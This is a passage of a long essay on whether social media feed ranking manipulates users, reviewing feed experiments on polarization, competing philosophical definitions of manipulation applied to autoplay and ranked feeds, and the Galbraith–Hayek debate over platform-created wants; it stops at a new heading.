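In a 2025 study in *Science*, Piccardi and colleagues kept X's algorithm but altered its output. They used a language model to find posts that combined several kinds of partisan hostility or antidemocratic opinion, such as support for political violence. A browser extension then moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others'. The experiment had 1,256 participants and ran for ten days in 2024, with the extension altering feeds for the last seven. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing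 party than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees cooler than theirs. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of long-run change in American partisan feeling. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the first could be as small as 0.15 degrees or as large as 4.06.

That study also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This counts against critics' view that engagement optimisation favours hatred in particular. Other research has found that hostility does attract engagement, so the question remains open.

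Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a bigger and longer test, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a browser extension to try five alternative rankings on the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 adults for six months around the 2024 election. One ranking raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity and lowered insults and outrage. Another added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. Taken together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which includes a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between feelings towards the two parties. Only the two rankings described here had a statistically significant effect on their own. The researchers think a platform that made the same changes would see a larger effect, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social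 media on phones.

Participants spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. X's own ranking evidently held these people's attention less well than it could have. A company can try to maximise engagement and fail, so some healthier feeds may not cost it money, despite its conflict of interest.

### Why earlier studies found nothing

Before these results came out, experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 election, published in 2023, had made ranking on Facebook and Instagram look politically harmless. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users to newest-first feeds for three months. People spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarization, political knowledge and other key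 attitudes did not detectably change. Nyhan and colleagues reduced the share of content from like-minded sources in 23,377 Facebook users' feeds from about 54% to 36%, also for three months, and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. In a third experiment, removing reshared posts from people's feeds left their polarization unchanged and reduced their knowledge of the news. Reason's *Do Social Media Algorithms Polarize Us?* (2023) presented these findings as a warning to politicians who expect a simple change of algorithm to repair public life.

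The older results conflict with the newer ones less than they seem to, partly because turning off an algorithm doesn't undo its earlier effects. In the X study, people who switched to the algorithm started following more conservative activists. Even their newest-first feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts and sees their posts. The Facebook and Instagram users of 2020 had been on ranked feeds before the experiment, so an experiment that switched them to newest-first order could easily miss an effect from years earlier.

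Gauthier and colleagues can't be sure this is the whole explanation. People who had chosen newest-first order before the experiment were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The result remained after adjusting for such differences, but these users may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they like control.

Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Stray and colleagues found an effect less than a quarter of that size, so the same effect could have been present on Facebook in 2020 without being detected. A libertarian can fairly say that the 2020 studies found no large effect, but not that there was no effect.

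The experiments also changed different things on different platforms. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts from the top of people's feeds and left most others alone. Showing the newest posts first changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, it brought more untrustworthy posts but fewer uncivil ones. Politics also takes up much less of Facebook than of X. Civic content made up about 7% of what the typical Facebook user saw in 2020, while about half the posts recorded in the X study were political.

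The choice of outcome may also matter. People's feelings about the parties are hard to change in a few weeks, and the X study found effects on opinions about current events but none on feelings about the parties.

Guess and colleagues compared newest-first feeds with Facebook's ordinary algorithm, but Meta's emergency measures changed that algorithm during the experiment. They reported that the algorithmic feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the same period, probably because of the emergency measures. This mainly weakens the claim that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding about attitudes less.

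Ranking can shift some adults' political opinions and feelings slightly, at least on a platform as political as X. These studies do not show what would happen if a whole platform changed its ranking. Politicians and other frequent posters would probably adapt, and an experiment on a few thousand people can't measure that.

### Newest first, newspapers and dessert menus

Libertarians can accept all of this and still deny that it counts against platforms. They can point out that chronological order favours people who post often. If someone follows ten friends who each post once a day and one shop that posts thirty times a day, the shop gets thirty of the forty places in the feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* challenges the idea of a neutral baseline for measuring what an algorithm amplifies.

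The X study shows how much the baseline matters. X's algorithm favoured conservatives compared with newest-first order. But liberal posts still made up 33% of the algorithmic feed and conservative posts 17%, so the feed favoured liberals if the baseline is equal numbers of each.

This reply works against anyone who demands equal treatment of all content, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the company's aim. The company earns more when the user stays another hour, and a chronological feed doesn't rank posts to keep her there. A shop that posts thirty times a day does gain from chronological order, but the user can see that it is crowding out her friends and unfollow it, whereas she can't see or remove a weight in the recommender.

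Newspapers and shops also arrange what they display to serve their own interests. An editor picks a front page that will sell, and a supermarket puts chocolate beside the till. Few people think adults need the state to protect them from either, so self-interest alone can't make such choices wrong. Television is an even closer comparison, because commercial channels have long sold their viewers' attention to advertisers.

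What a feed adds is mostly a matter of degree. A newspaper prints one front page for all its readers, who can compare notes and complain about its slant. A feed gives each user a different page, based on what that user lingered over yesterday, and hardly anyone else sees it. That makes the influence harder to detect and probably more precise, though predictions about individuals are still poor. It doesn't make the influence wrongful. (Whether the law should treat ranking as a kind of editing is a question about free speech.)

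The comparison with newspapers also creates a problem for libertarians who use it. Editors do more than pass on what readers ask for. If ranking resembles editing, the company shares responsibility for the result, and its defenders can't also claim that the feed simply reflects what users want. David Lazer, a political scientist who worked on the 2020 studies, has made statements that support both views. When the studies came out, Fortune (2023) reported his view that ranking makes it easier for people to follow their own inclinations. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Immoderate Proposal*, he and a co-author wrote that Meta will still be "choosing the speech you see", whatever its moderation rules. Both can be true, because people have many inclinations and a company can choose which ones to serve.

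The libertarian's best reply is that a channel can have an aim without manipulating anyone. A waiter who brings the dessert menu unasked hopes to sell a dessert, but that isn't manipulation. Nor is changing someone's mind, since good arguments do that too. The people in the X study read other people's posts, followed some of the writers and came to agree with them a little more. A critic who calls this manipulation has to explain what was wrong with it apart from the result.

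Even the researchers who tried to improve feeds had aims of their own. Stray and colleagues wanted less hostility between parties, which isn't why most people open Facebook, and their participants reported slightly worse experiences on average. If a ranking were manipulative whenever it served an aim other than the user's, these rankings would be manipulative, and so would any ranking that a government designed for the public good. This reply succeeds, so critics need an account of manipulation that considers how a platform influences people as well as why.

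### Whose default it is

The lack of neutrality weakens one argument against the test rule, which is that the state would be interfering with a feed that otherwise reflects only what each user wants. The company has already chosen where users start, and it had a financial interest in that choice. In the X study, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, when the study began. Some of them surely prefer it, and others have probably never thought about it. A libertarian can still defend the company's right to choose the default by appealing to ownership or competition, but can't defend the present default by claiming that the company isn't influencing what users see.

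Newest-first order would stop the company from ranking posts to keep people on the platform, but the company would still want them to stay. It could send more notifications or ask every user each morning whether to turn personalised ranking back on. The rule's drafters would have to deal with those tactics separately.

The experiments suggest that under the rule, people who already have accounts would spend less time on the platform, although Fortune reports that users in the 2020 experiment spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites instead. They might see more political and untrustworthy posts, and their political attitudes would probably stay much the same for months. These effects would be weaker than in the experiments, because anyone could switch back. New users might be affected more, since they would choose whom to follow before the algorithm had suggested anyone. The experiments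 did not test autoplay or endless scrolling, which are two of the three features in the rule.

A legislator who cites manipulation to justify the rule has so far shown that the company has a motive and that its ranking can have an effect. She still has to show that the company keeps people on the feed by manipulating them, not just by offering things they like, as the waiter does with the dessert menu.

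## Choose a test for manipulation

A legislator needs to know what manipulation is to explain why a feed does or doesn't differ from the waiter with the dessert menu. Philosophers disagree about this, but most of them place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Plenty of innocent behaviour also falls between the two, such as dressing up for a job interview, which is neither an argument nor a threat.

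The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates the question of what manipulation is from the question of when it is wrong. If a legislator defines manipulation as wrongful influence, she has to prove that ranking is wrong before she can call it manipulation. The word then adds nothing to her argument. She is better off with a definition that describes something she can observe and leaves open how bad it is.

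### Five cases

Definitions of manipulation are easier to judge when each is applied to the same examples. Small changes in the facts of an example can change whether it counts as manipulation.

- **A false notice.** A shopping site tells a customer that a coat is "almost sold out" when the warehouse is full of them.
- **Autoplay.** When a video ends, another starts after a five-second countdown unless the viewer taps to stop it.
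- **A ranked feed.** A recommender system sorts videos by how long it expects this user to watch each one. Nobody at the company tells it what sort of video to prefer.
- **A timed notification.** A woman has resolved to stop using an app late at night. The app's software has learned that she usually gives in at about half past eleven, when she is tired, so it holds back a true message about a friend's photograph until then.
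- **A headline.** A newspaper prints a true but alarming headline, which the editor picked because it would sell.

### Going around a person's reason

The most familiar idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. On the strict version, an influence manipulates people if it produces behaviour in which deliberation plays no part. Subliminal advertising would be a perfect example if it worked the way people imagine, but it probably doesn't. Facebook provided a real example in 2012, when it altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. As Sunstein recounts in *Manipulation* (2025), the company showed some users fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words to see whether the emotions they displayed would change, and they did. Someone whose mood sinks because the day's posts are gloomy hasn't reasoned their way to feeling worse.

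The strict version leaves out most of what people ordinarily call manipulation. The target of a guilt trip usually thinks about it a lot, and nagging works only if the target is listening. A definition that covers every influence that isn't rational would be too broad, because it would include graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body and a parent asking a child how she would feel if someone took her toy.

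Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that no version of the idea can work, because a manipulator can succeed through the target's own good reasoning. In one of his examples, a candidate who doesn't believe in God quotes Scripture to win religious voters. He hasn't bypassed their reasoning, because his plan depends on them inferring that he shares their values. Perhaps he has *subverted* it by getting them to reason from something false. But Gorin also describes a man who plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To earn your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and true information. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Everything he got you to believe was true and you had good reasons to believe it, yet if you later read his diary, you could fairly say that he had been manipulating you.

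Gorin argues that manipulators care whether a reason will work on you, not whether it is a good one, so they may use a good reason when it works best. If he is right, a platform can't disprove a charge of manipulation by showing that its users think about what they watch or that the videos are accurate.

The adviser had a secret plan, and so do the manipulators in Gorin's other cases of good arguments, such as a presidential candidate who campaigns on popular policies in order to enact an unpopular one. The intuition that they are manipulating people weakens without the secrecy. If the adviser had said on the first day, "I'm being helpful so that you'll trust me," you might have found him odd, but you could have allowed for his motive. So the cases show that manipulation doesn't require bypassing reason, but they leave open whether it is the manipulators' indifference or their secrecy that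 makes them manipulators.

### Tricks and pressure

The philosopher Robert Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when a person dwells on something that hardly matters to the decision. Iago is the model manipulator because he gives Othello false beliefs, and suspicion and jealousy that Desdemona's conduct doesn't justify.

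Whether an act is manipulative depends on the manipulator's own norms, just as whether you have lied depends on what you believed to be true. By this definition, a platform designer who sincerely believes that people benefit from watching more videos isn't tricking anyone, even if the belief is absurd.

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* offers several cases that Noggle's definition seems to miss. Mark, a dreadful cook, tells his wife to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself. Taylor hates drinking, but drinks because he would otherwise lose his cheap room in a fraternity house. Neither Mark's wife nor Taylor has to believe anything false or feel anything unreasonable. A school cafeteria manager puts the salad where pupils will reach for it because he wants them to eat it, not because he hopes for faulty thinking.

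Mark and the fraternity are using pressure, which some philosophers treat as a form of manipulation in its own right. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) imagine a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't persuaded, and could refuse, but finds it awkward and gives way. Manipulation here means attaching a drawback to refusal, though not one serious enough to amount to coercion. This account doesn't cover Iago, who manipulates Othello without pressuring him, so most writers who discuss pressure say only that it is one way to manipulate people. Even that may count too much as manipulation. A shop that truthfully announces that its sale ends on Sunday attaches a drawback to waiting, but it has only told customers something useful.

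One could join the two accounts with an "or", as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 when he defined manipulation as deception or playing on a person's supposed weakness. Noggle's 2025 theory tries to explain what the two have in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now thinks that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty belief or feeling, or an akratic choice, which goes against the person's own better judgement, as when Taylor thinks he shouldn't drink but drinks anyway.

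Under the 1996 definition, it is hard to say what is wrong with the timed notification, since the friend did post a photograph and the woman would like to see it. The notification is clearly manipulative under the 2025 definition, because it succeeds when she acts against her own resolution. But the 2025 definition raises Rizzo and Whitman's question of how an outsider could know that her resolution, and not her late-night choice, was her better judgement.

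### Influence that people can't see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally influencing a person's decision while keeping the influence hidden and exploiting some vulnerability in how the person decides. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision.

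This fits many worries about software. Companies can collect data that reveals when someone is vulnerable, and an app can respond at that moment, which a billboard can't do. Susser and colleagues imagine a bank that aims advertisements for expensive loans at people who are financially desperate. The borrower sees an ordinary advertisement and doesn't know why it appeared.

The standard objection to this definition is that guilt trips are manipulative even though the target usually sees exactly what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that the guilt-tripper is probably trying to hide the strategy and failing. Once people notice an influence, they can take it into account like any other. That reply is plausible for a relative who sighs and says not to worry about her, but not for a teenager who asks for a new phone forty times, since the teenager isn't trying to hide anything. A defender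 of the definition has to say that nagging isn't manipulation, which some people will readily accept.

For platforms, the harder problem is saying what has to be hidden. Most adults know that the company behind a video app wants them to keep watching, but hardly any could explain why the app showed them a particular video. Feeds are mostly open about their influence if users only need to know the company's general aim. But if users must know how the system picked each item, then the influence of nearly all complex software is hidden, including that of spam filters. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any answer fits every context, since a person may not know how a system decides, how its developers trained it, or even whether it is running.

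Fewer influences count as manipulation if they must exploit a vulnerability. Susser and colleagues think a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it helps people reflect. They think placing healthy food at eye level plausibly is, because it works through a bias that people don't notice, though it may still be justified. By the same reasoning, a feed that uses a person's love of gardening to choose videos would be harmless, but one that found and used her loneliness might not be. A recommender system doesn't separate interests from vulnerabilities, since it uses both as patterns that predict viewing.

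### Reflection and reasons

Sunstein's earlier definition of manipulation covered statements and actions that don't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the first chapter of his book, he defines it as influence that "does not respect" this capacity. This definition covers Iago's lies, hidden influence and the midnight alert, because each gets in the way of a considered decision.

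Sunstein's older wording also covers some things that seem harmless, such as a friend telling jokes to cheer you up, which doesn't engage your capacity for deliberative choice. It leaves a judge to decide how much engagement is sufficient. The newer wording replaces that question with one about respect, but whether a feed respects its users is roughly what the libertarian and the critic already disagree about. Sunstein accepts that no definition captures all manipulation, but he has little doubt that the concept applies to social media. He writes that social media companies want people's attention and can work out how to lead them down rabbit holes.

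Klenk asks instead why the influencer chose this method. A persuader wants you to act because you see the reasons for acting, and would switch methods if this one didn't reveal any. A manipulator picks whatever works, whether or not it reveals reasons. Klenk compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, in which the speaker, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether the words are true. Klenk first described manipulation as negligent or careless influence, but that suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), he describes it as indifferent instead.

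Indifference gives a single explanation for cases that are difficult for the other accounts. Mark would use whatever threat got the lunch eaten, the cafeteria manager cares whether pupils choose the salad and not how they choose it, and Gorin's adviser used good arguments only because they earned trust. Klenk also applies it to YouTube's "watch next" feature, which picks videos that will keep people watching. If an extremist video does that best, the system offers it, whether or not the user has any reason to watch it.

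The waiter example is a problem for Klenk's account. Suppose the waiter brings the menu because menus sell desserts, and would bring a trolley instead if trolleys sold more. He is choosing whatever works, so on Klenk's account he is manipulating his customers. Klenk can tolerate this result to some extent, because he thinks manipulation is often acceptable, for instance between lovers or when parents deal with small children. But he also says that it remains a challenge to avoid classifying too much as manipulation, at least for generative AI.

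Entertainment raises a further difficulty. If someone opens an app to laugh, the first seconds of a funny video show her the reason to watch it. A system that predicts viewing time will often select videos because people enjoy them, and in those cases its ranking tracks their reasons. The critic has to look at cases where people watch videos they don't enjoy, such as one they finish and then wish they had skipped. If the system still puts that video first, it is ranking by viewing time rather than by the user's reasons.

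### When nobody meant to manipulate

Manipulation usually involves an intention. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, repeat the philosopher Marcia Baron's example of someone who apologises for manipulating a friend but says he never meant to and didn't realise he was doing it. The apology sounds strange, and many philosophers conclude that only something capable of having intentions can manipulate. Some, such as Noggle (1996), also require a more specific intention.

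A recommender system predicts, multiplies and sorts, and may have nothing that deserves to be called an intention. Its engineers may have intended only to show people things they would like. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post by the philosopher Jessica Pepp and colleagues, gives an invented example of this. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest interesting videos and advertisements, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, the algorithm does something the engineer did not foresee, showing Americans of all political views videos that urge insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic, while others are horrified but can't look away.

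It seems natural to say that the horrified viewers have been manipulated. A definition without intention would allow this by counting any influence that bypasses people's reasoning as manipulation, but it seems too broad. If Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger in a restaurant who looks like his former drinking partner and suddenly wants to get drunk, this definition implies that the stranger manipulated him, even though the stranger only went out to dinner and did not intend to influence him.

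Pepp and colleagues therefore propose two conditions. A feature or behaviour is manipulative if

1. it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and
2. this tendency is part of the explanation of why the feature or behaviour exists.

The hypothetical Instagram algorithm shows propaganda partly because propaganda gets people to watch more than they would have rationally chosen to. Training selected for that effect, much as a designer would have chosen it. The stranger's face, by contrast, wasn't selected for its effect on Daniel.

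The proposal solves the problem of intention without declaring every influence manipulative, but it has awkward cases. A catchy tune may stay on the radio because people can't get it out of their heads, and calling the tune manipulative seems excessive. The proposal's comparison also requires some way to find out what viewers would have *rationally chosen*.

### Can the company's intentions stand in for the system's?

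A critic could avoid the puzzle by blaming the company. This works well for features that somebody designed, such as autoplay. People at the company decided to add it and saw what it did to viewing time, so it clearly serves the company's purpose.

A test based on intent works less well for what a trained model does. The company wants longer sessions but lets training determine how to get them, so it intends the result without intending any particular method. Baron thinks this can be enough, because a manipulator needs only to aim at getting people to do something and be reckless about how. A company that trains a system to maximise viewing, and never checks what the system has learned to exploit, fits that description fairly well.

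A company can also learn of an effect that nobody there intended. Suppose its tests show that a new version of the ranking gains most of its extra minutes from people who had tried to stop. If the company reads the result and keeps the new version, it has accepted the method and can no longer use the excuse that the software did something unexpected.

Statements by individuals are limited evidence of manipulation. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, said the company had knowingly set out to "exploit a vulnerability in human psychology". Klenk points out that the link between an intention like this and the influence on any individual user is tenuous and hard to trace. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, a critic would also have to show that people at the company thought their users' desires or feelings were faulty, so a company whose staff all loved their own product would not count as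 manipulative.

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk starts from the user instead. He says Othello would be just as manipulated if Iago turned out to be a robot. Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, whoever or whatever was responsible. That may be a good account of what victims complain about, but a legislator can't use it to prove manipulation, because she would first need to know that the ranking wrongs the user.

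### The accounts applied to the five cases

| Account | False notice | Autoplay | Ranked feed | Timed notification | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strict version | No, the buyer reasons from a false belief | Yes, for viewers who never decide | Mostly no | Partly | No |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Yes | No | Only if someone at the company aims at faulty desires or feelings | Only if the sender thinks she shouldn't want it | Only if the editor thinks the alarm is excessive |
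| Pressure | Yes, mildly | Hardly, as one tap stops it | No | Yes, if playing on a weakness is enough | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes | Doubtful, as the countdown is visible | Depends on what users have to know | Yes | No |
| Reflective choice | Yes | Probably | Depends on how much reflection is enough | Yes | Depends on how much reflection is enough |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
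| Bypassing that explains the feature (Pepp and colleagues) | Yes, if misleading people counts as bypassing | Yes, if the company keeps it because viewers don't decide | Yes, for videos that rank high for that reason | Yes | Only if it sells by getting a reaction before thought |

Every account except the strict version of bypassing counts the false notice as manipulation, and Mill and Nozick would both condemn it as deceit. The timed notification also looks manipulative on most accounts, because it works covertly and targets the moment when the woman is least able to keep her resolution.

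Whether autoplay is manipulation depends on whether a company must only be open about its influence or must also leave room for a choice. Everyone can see the countdown to the next video, but viewers may not notice that they will keep watching until they decide to stop.

The accounts disagree most about the ranked feed, partly over intention and partly over the difference between a ranking method and its results. Klenk can condemn the feed once he knows it sorts by viewing time. Under Pepp and colleagues' proposal, someone has to examine why particular videos rank high. A bread-making video that people enjoy and a quarrel they can't stop watching may have the same predicted viewing time, but only the quarrel holds their attention by bypassing their judgement.

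The test rule doesn't cover false notices or timed notifications, which are the cases where the charge of manipulation is strongest.

### How a definition can settle the argument in advance

A critic who adopts Klenk's account can conclude that X manipulates its users from X's published code alone, because the code shows that the system ranks posts by predicted responses. She needs no evidence of how the ranking affects users. But the same reasoning applies to the headline and the waiter, so she can no longer say that a feed is worse than a newspaper. It also makes it much less plausible that manipulation alone is grounds for a law.

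A libertarian who adopts Noggle's 1996 definition can win the argument just as quickly, also without any facts about users. He asks who at the company was trying to give users faulty desires, and when nobody can name anyone, he concludes that the feed doesn't manipulate them. Under this definition, a company could protect itself by making sure its staff never found out what the software had learned.

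Whichever definition one picks, a company can't defend the order it chose for a feed just by pointing out that every feed needs one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, with the example of Jones, a passenger on a crowded underground train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse Jones when he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. Likewise, the order of posts will always have some influence, but the company is still answerable for choosing an order because of its effect.

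Several philosophers have given up on a single definition. Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster of features that come in degrees, such as exploiting psychological weaknesses, lacking transparency and having effects the person doesn't want. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than naming the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether that sort of influence is objectionable. This is good advice for anyone drafting a rule, because both sides can investigate a claim like "it keeps people watching who would have stopped if asked", but they may not be able to investigate "it is manipulative".

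The same standard should apply to the state. Defaults work partly because people don't get round to changing them, including defaults that a legislature chooses. If autoplay is manipulative simply because it benefits from inertia, then so is the test rule. Its supporters can say that a law is public and that nobody profits from the inertia, but then they are relying on hiddenness or motive, not on inertia alone.

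### What evidence would count

Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation by AI systems differ and discuss how one might measure each, but they don't offer a definition of their own.

**Incentives.** A system has an incentive to change people if changing them raises the reward it receives in training. Researchers can check for this by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's choices to their effects, and from those effects to the reward. The incentive exists if a path of arrows leads from a choice to the reward through a change in the user. For example, a recommender trained on a month's total viewing would receive more reward for showing someone quarrels today if this made her keener on them next week. A system trained only on the next response lacks this path, though repeated retraining and adjustment by the company may still push it toward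 changing users.

**Intent.** A system has intent in this sense if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective. This doesn't imply that it is conscious. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. Foresight is the hardest of these to establish without access to the model's inner workings. Another approach is to see whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. If alarming videos stopped holding people's attention and the retrained system stopped showing them, that would suggest it had shown them because they held attention.

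**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is unreliable, because people tend to say yes to leading questions and may misunderstand the software. They can also miss effects. In the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, most participants noticed no effect from a week of rearranged posts. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about an influence is either persuaded, if they agree to it, or coerced, if they don't. Autoplay fits neither description, because someone can watch the countdown and not really agree to another video, yet still be free to stop it with one tap.

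**Harm.** A natural test is whether the person would have been better off without the influence. Applying it requires choosing a comparison, such as a newest-first feed, a rival's feed or no platform at all, and judging which changes are bad. The researchers mention software that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn faster. It is meant to change what students believe, so influence alone can't be the objection.

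The accounts of manipulation need different mixtures of this evidence.

| Account | What someone would have to show | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | People act without deciding to | Experiments that add a moment to decide |
| Trickery | Somebody aimed at a belief, desire or feeling they considered faulty | Internal messages, design documents, testimony |
| Pressure | Refusing has a cost, and the cost is what moves people | The steps needed to refuse, and experiments that remove them |
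| Hidden influence | Users don't know and couldn't easily find out, and the influence exploits a weakness | Tests of what users understand, and experiments that tell them |
| Reflective choice | The feature leaves too little room for reflection | Experiments that add a moment to decide, plus an agreed standard for "too little" |
| Indifference to reasons | The company or system would have used the method whether or not it revealed reasons | The aims given to the system, and records of which versions the company kept |
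| Bypassing that explains the feature | People act without deciding, and the feature exists partly for that reason | Both the experiments and the company's records |

The list doesn't include bad choices. The writer Sarah Skwire has complained that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call some sales practices manipulative because they find the resulting purchases irrational. Someone who watches videos until two in the morning may be making a mistake that nobody induced, or no mistake at all.

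Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tests autoplay on 2,000 viewers who have just finished a video. Half get autoplay, and 700 of them watch the next video. The company offers the other half the same video with two equally prominent buttons, "play" and "stop", and 450 of them press "play". So about 250 of the 700 viewers who continued under autoplay, or a little over a third, apparently did so because the company didn't ask them. If the company's records showed that it kept autoplay to get those extra views, both conditions proposed by Pepp and colleagues would seem to hold.

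The test needs one more check, because some people skip a decision by choice. A man who plays videos while he cooks doesn't want to wash his hands every ten minutes to press a button. Autoplay carries out a decision he made at the start. The company could ask viewers beforehand whether they want the next video to start by itself, and leave out those who say yes.

The proposal by Pepp and colleagues is the best of these tests for judging the test rule. It requires facts about what happens to users, so neither side can win by definition. It can be applied to a trained system without guessing at the system's mind, and it treats newspapers and feeds alike. It should be read as covering deceit too, so that the false notice counts as manipulation. Hiddenness and harm are worth recording separately, since they may affect how serious the manipulation is even if they don't define it.

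On this test, the case against autoplay as a default could be fairly strong if the evidence came out as in the example. The case against ranking would have to be limited to particular kinds of content or ways of scoring it. An adult who switches autoplay on has decided to let the videos run, so autoplay would be much harder to call manipulative under the test rule than it is now. This conclusion takes at face value the answer a user gives when she gets to decide, and a critic may object that years of using the feed have already shaped that answer.

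## Decide whether wants shaped by a platform are the user's own

Suppose the test rule takes effect, and that evening a man who has used a video app for six years turns autoplay back on. A libertarian accepts this as what he wants. A critic replies that the app spent six years teaching him to want autoplay, so his choice shows the app's influence rather than a preference of his own. If the critic is right, no choice by a heavy user can count in a platform's favour, and a rule that leaves the decision to adults achieves very little.

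Economists and philosophers had much the same dispute about advertising. Their arguments settle a good part of the question, although they were about sellers who send everyone the same message.

### Demons, novels and detergent

In *The Dependence Effect*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) imagines a man attacked every morning by demons that make him crave silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. If the demons come on their own, it makes sense to find him shirts. But if he bred them himself, and each purchase stirs them up further, he might wonder whether he needs more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith thought rich societies resembled the second case. Producers make goods and then advertise to make people want them, and each person's purchases make the neighbours want the same things. He called this the dependence effect, and concluded that nobody can defend production as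 satisfying wants if the production creates those wants.

Platforms often cite the hours people spend on them as proof that people value the service, which is the kind of argument Galbraith attacked. The proof is much weaker if the feed created the appetite for those hours. But Galbraith's conclusion only removes one argument in favour of production, and doesn't show that satisfying a created want harms anyone. He was arguing about how urgently a rich society needs more goods, not about whether anyone should tell adults what to watch.

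Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepts Galbraith's premise that many wants would not exist if nobody produced the things that satisfy them, but denies that this makes those wants unimportant. He says our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and we learn the rest by seeing what other people enjoy. Nobody would want to read Jane Austen if nobody had written novels, and schools try to give pupils a taste for literature. If Galbraith's conclusion followed, Hayek argues, all of art would be unimportant.

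This defeats the simplest version of the critic's case. A woman who discovered bread-making through TikTok has a real interest in it, and it would be silly to discount that interest because a recommender system introduced her to the hobby. The critic also can't treat the wants she had before she installed the app as her true ones, since those came from her parents, school and television.

Hayek concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could "deliberately determine" what consumers want. He thinks no producer can, because rival sellers pull the consumer in other directions and the example of other people usually matters more than any one seller's pressure. This claim about how markets work could be true of breakfast cereal and false of something else. Hayek's reply also doesn't distinguish between good ways of acquiring a want, such as being taught, and bad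 ones, such as being hypnotized.

Murray Rothbard went further than Hayek. In the Mises Institute's *Professor Galbraith and the Sin of Affluence*, a section of his book *Man, Economy, and State* (1962), he denies that advertising can create wants at all, because each person has to adopt the ideas he acts on. If advertisements determined what people want, he argues, Galbraith could not have resisted them long enough to write a book against them. Rothbard adds that firms have little reason to create wants, because it is cheaper to discover that people would like a cleanser that needs no rubbing than to persuade them that cleansers ought to be blue. This is why firms spend so much on market research. And a customer who finds that she still has to rub with the new cleanser won't buy it again.

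Later events support Rothbard and Hayek on this point. In 1967 Galbraith said that General Motors' designs simply set the fashion. The company then had about half of the American car market. By 2005 its share had fallen by more than half, according to Econlib's biography of Galbraith.

Rothbard's joke about Galbraith's resistance to advertising shows only that advertising doesn't work on everyone. A feed could increase average evening use by ten minutes and leave many users unaffected. His argument about cost is better, and it probably explains most of what recommender systems do, since finding cooking videos for someone who likes cooking is easier than interesting her in something else. However, he assumes that creating a want takes an expensive campaign. A recommender can test someone's interest in a new subject by adding one video to her feed, and the company can learn what she is starting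 to like from the same records it uses to track what she already likes.

The test of the cleanser doesn't work well for feeds either. A buyer can check an advertisement's promise about a cleanser by using it, but a feed that leaves someone a little keener on quarrels every week comes with no promise for her to check.

### Wanting to want it

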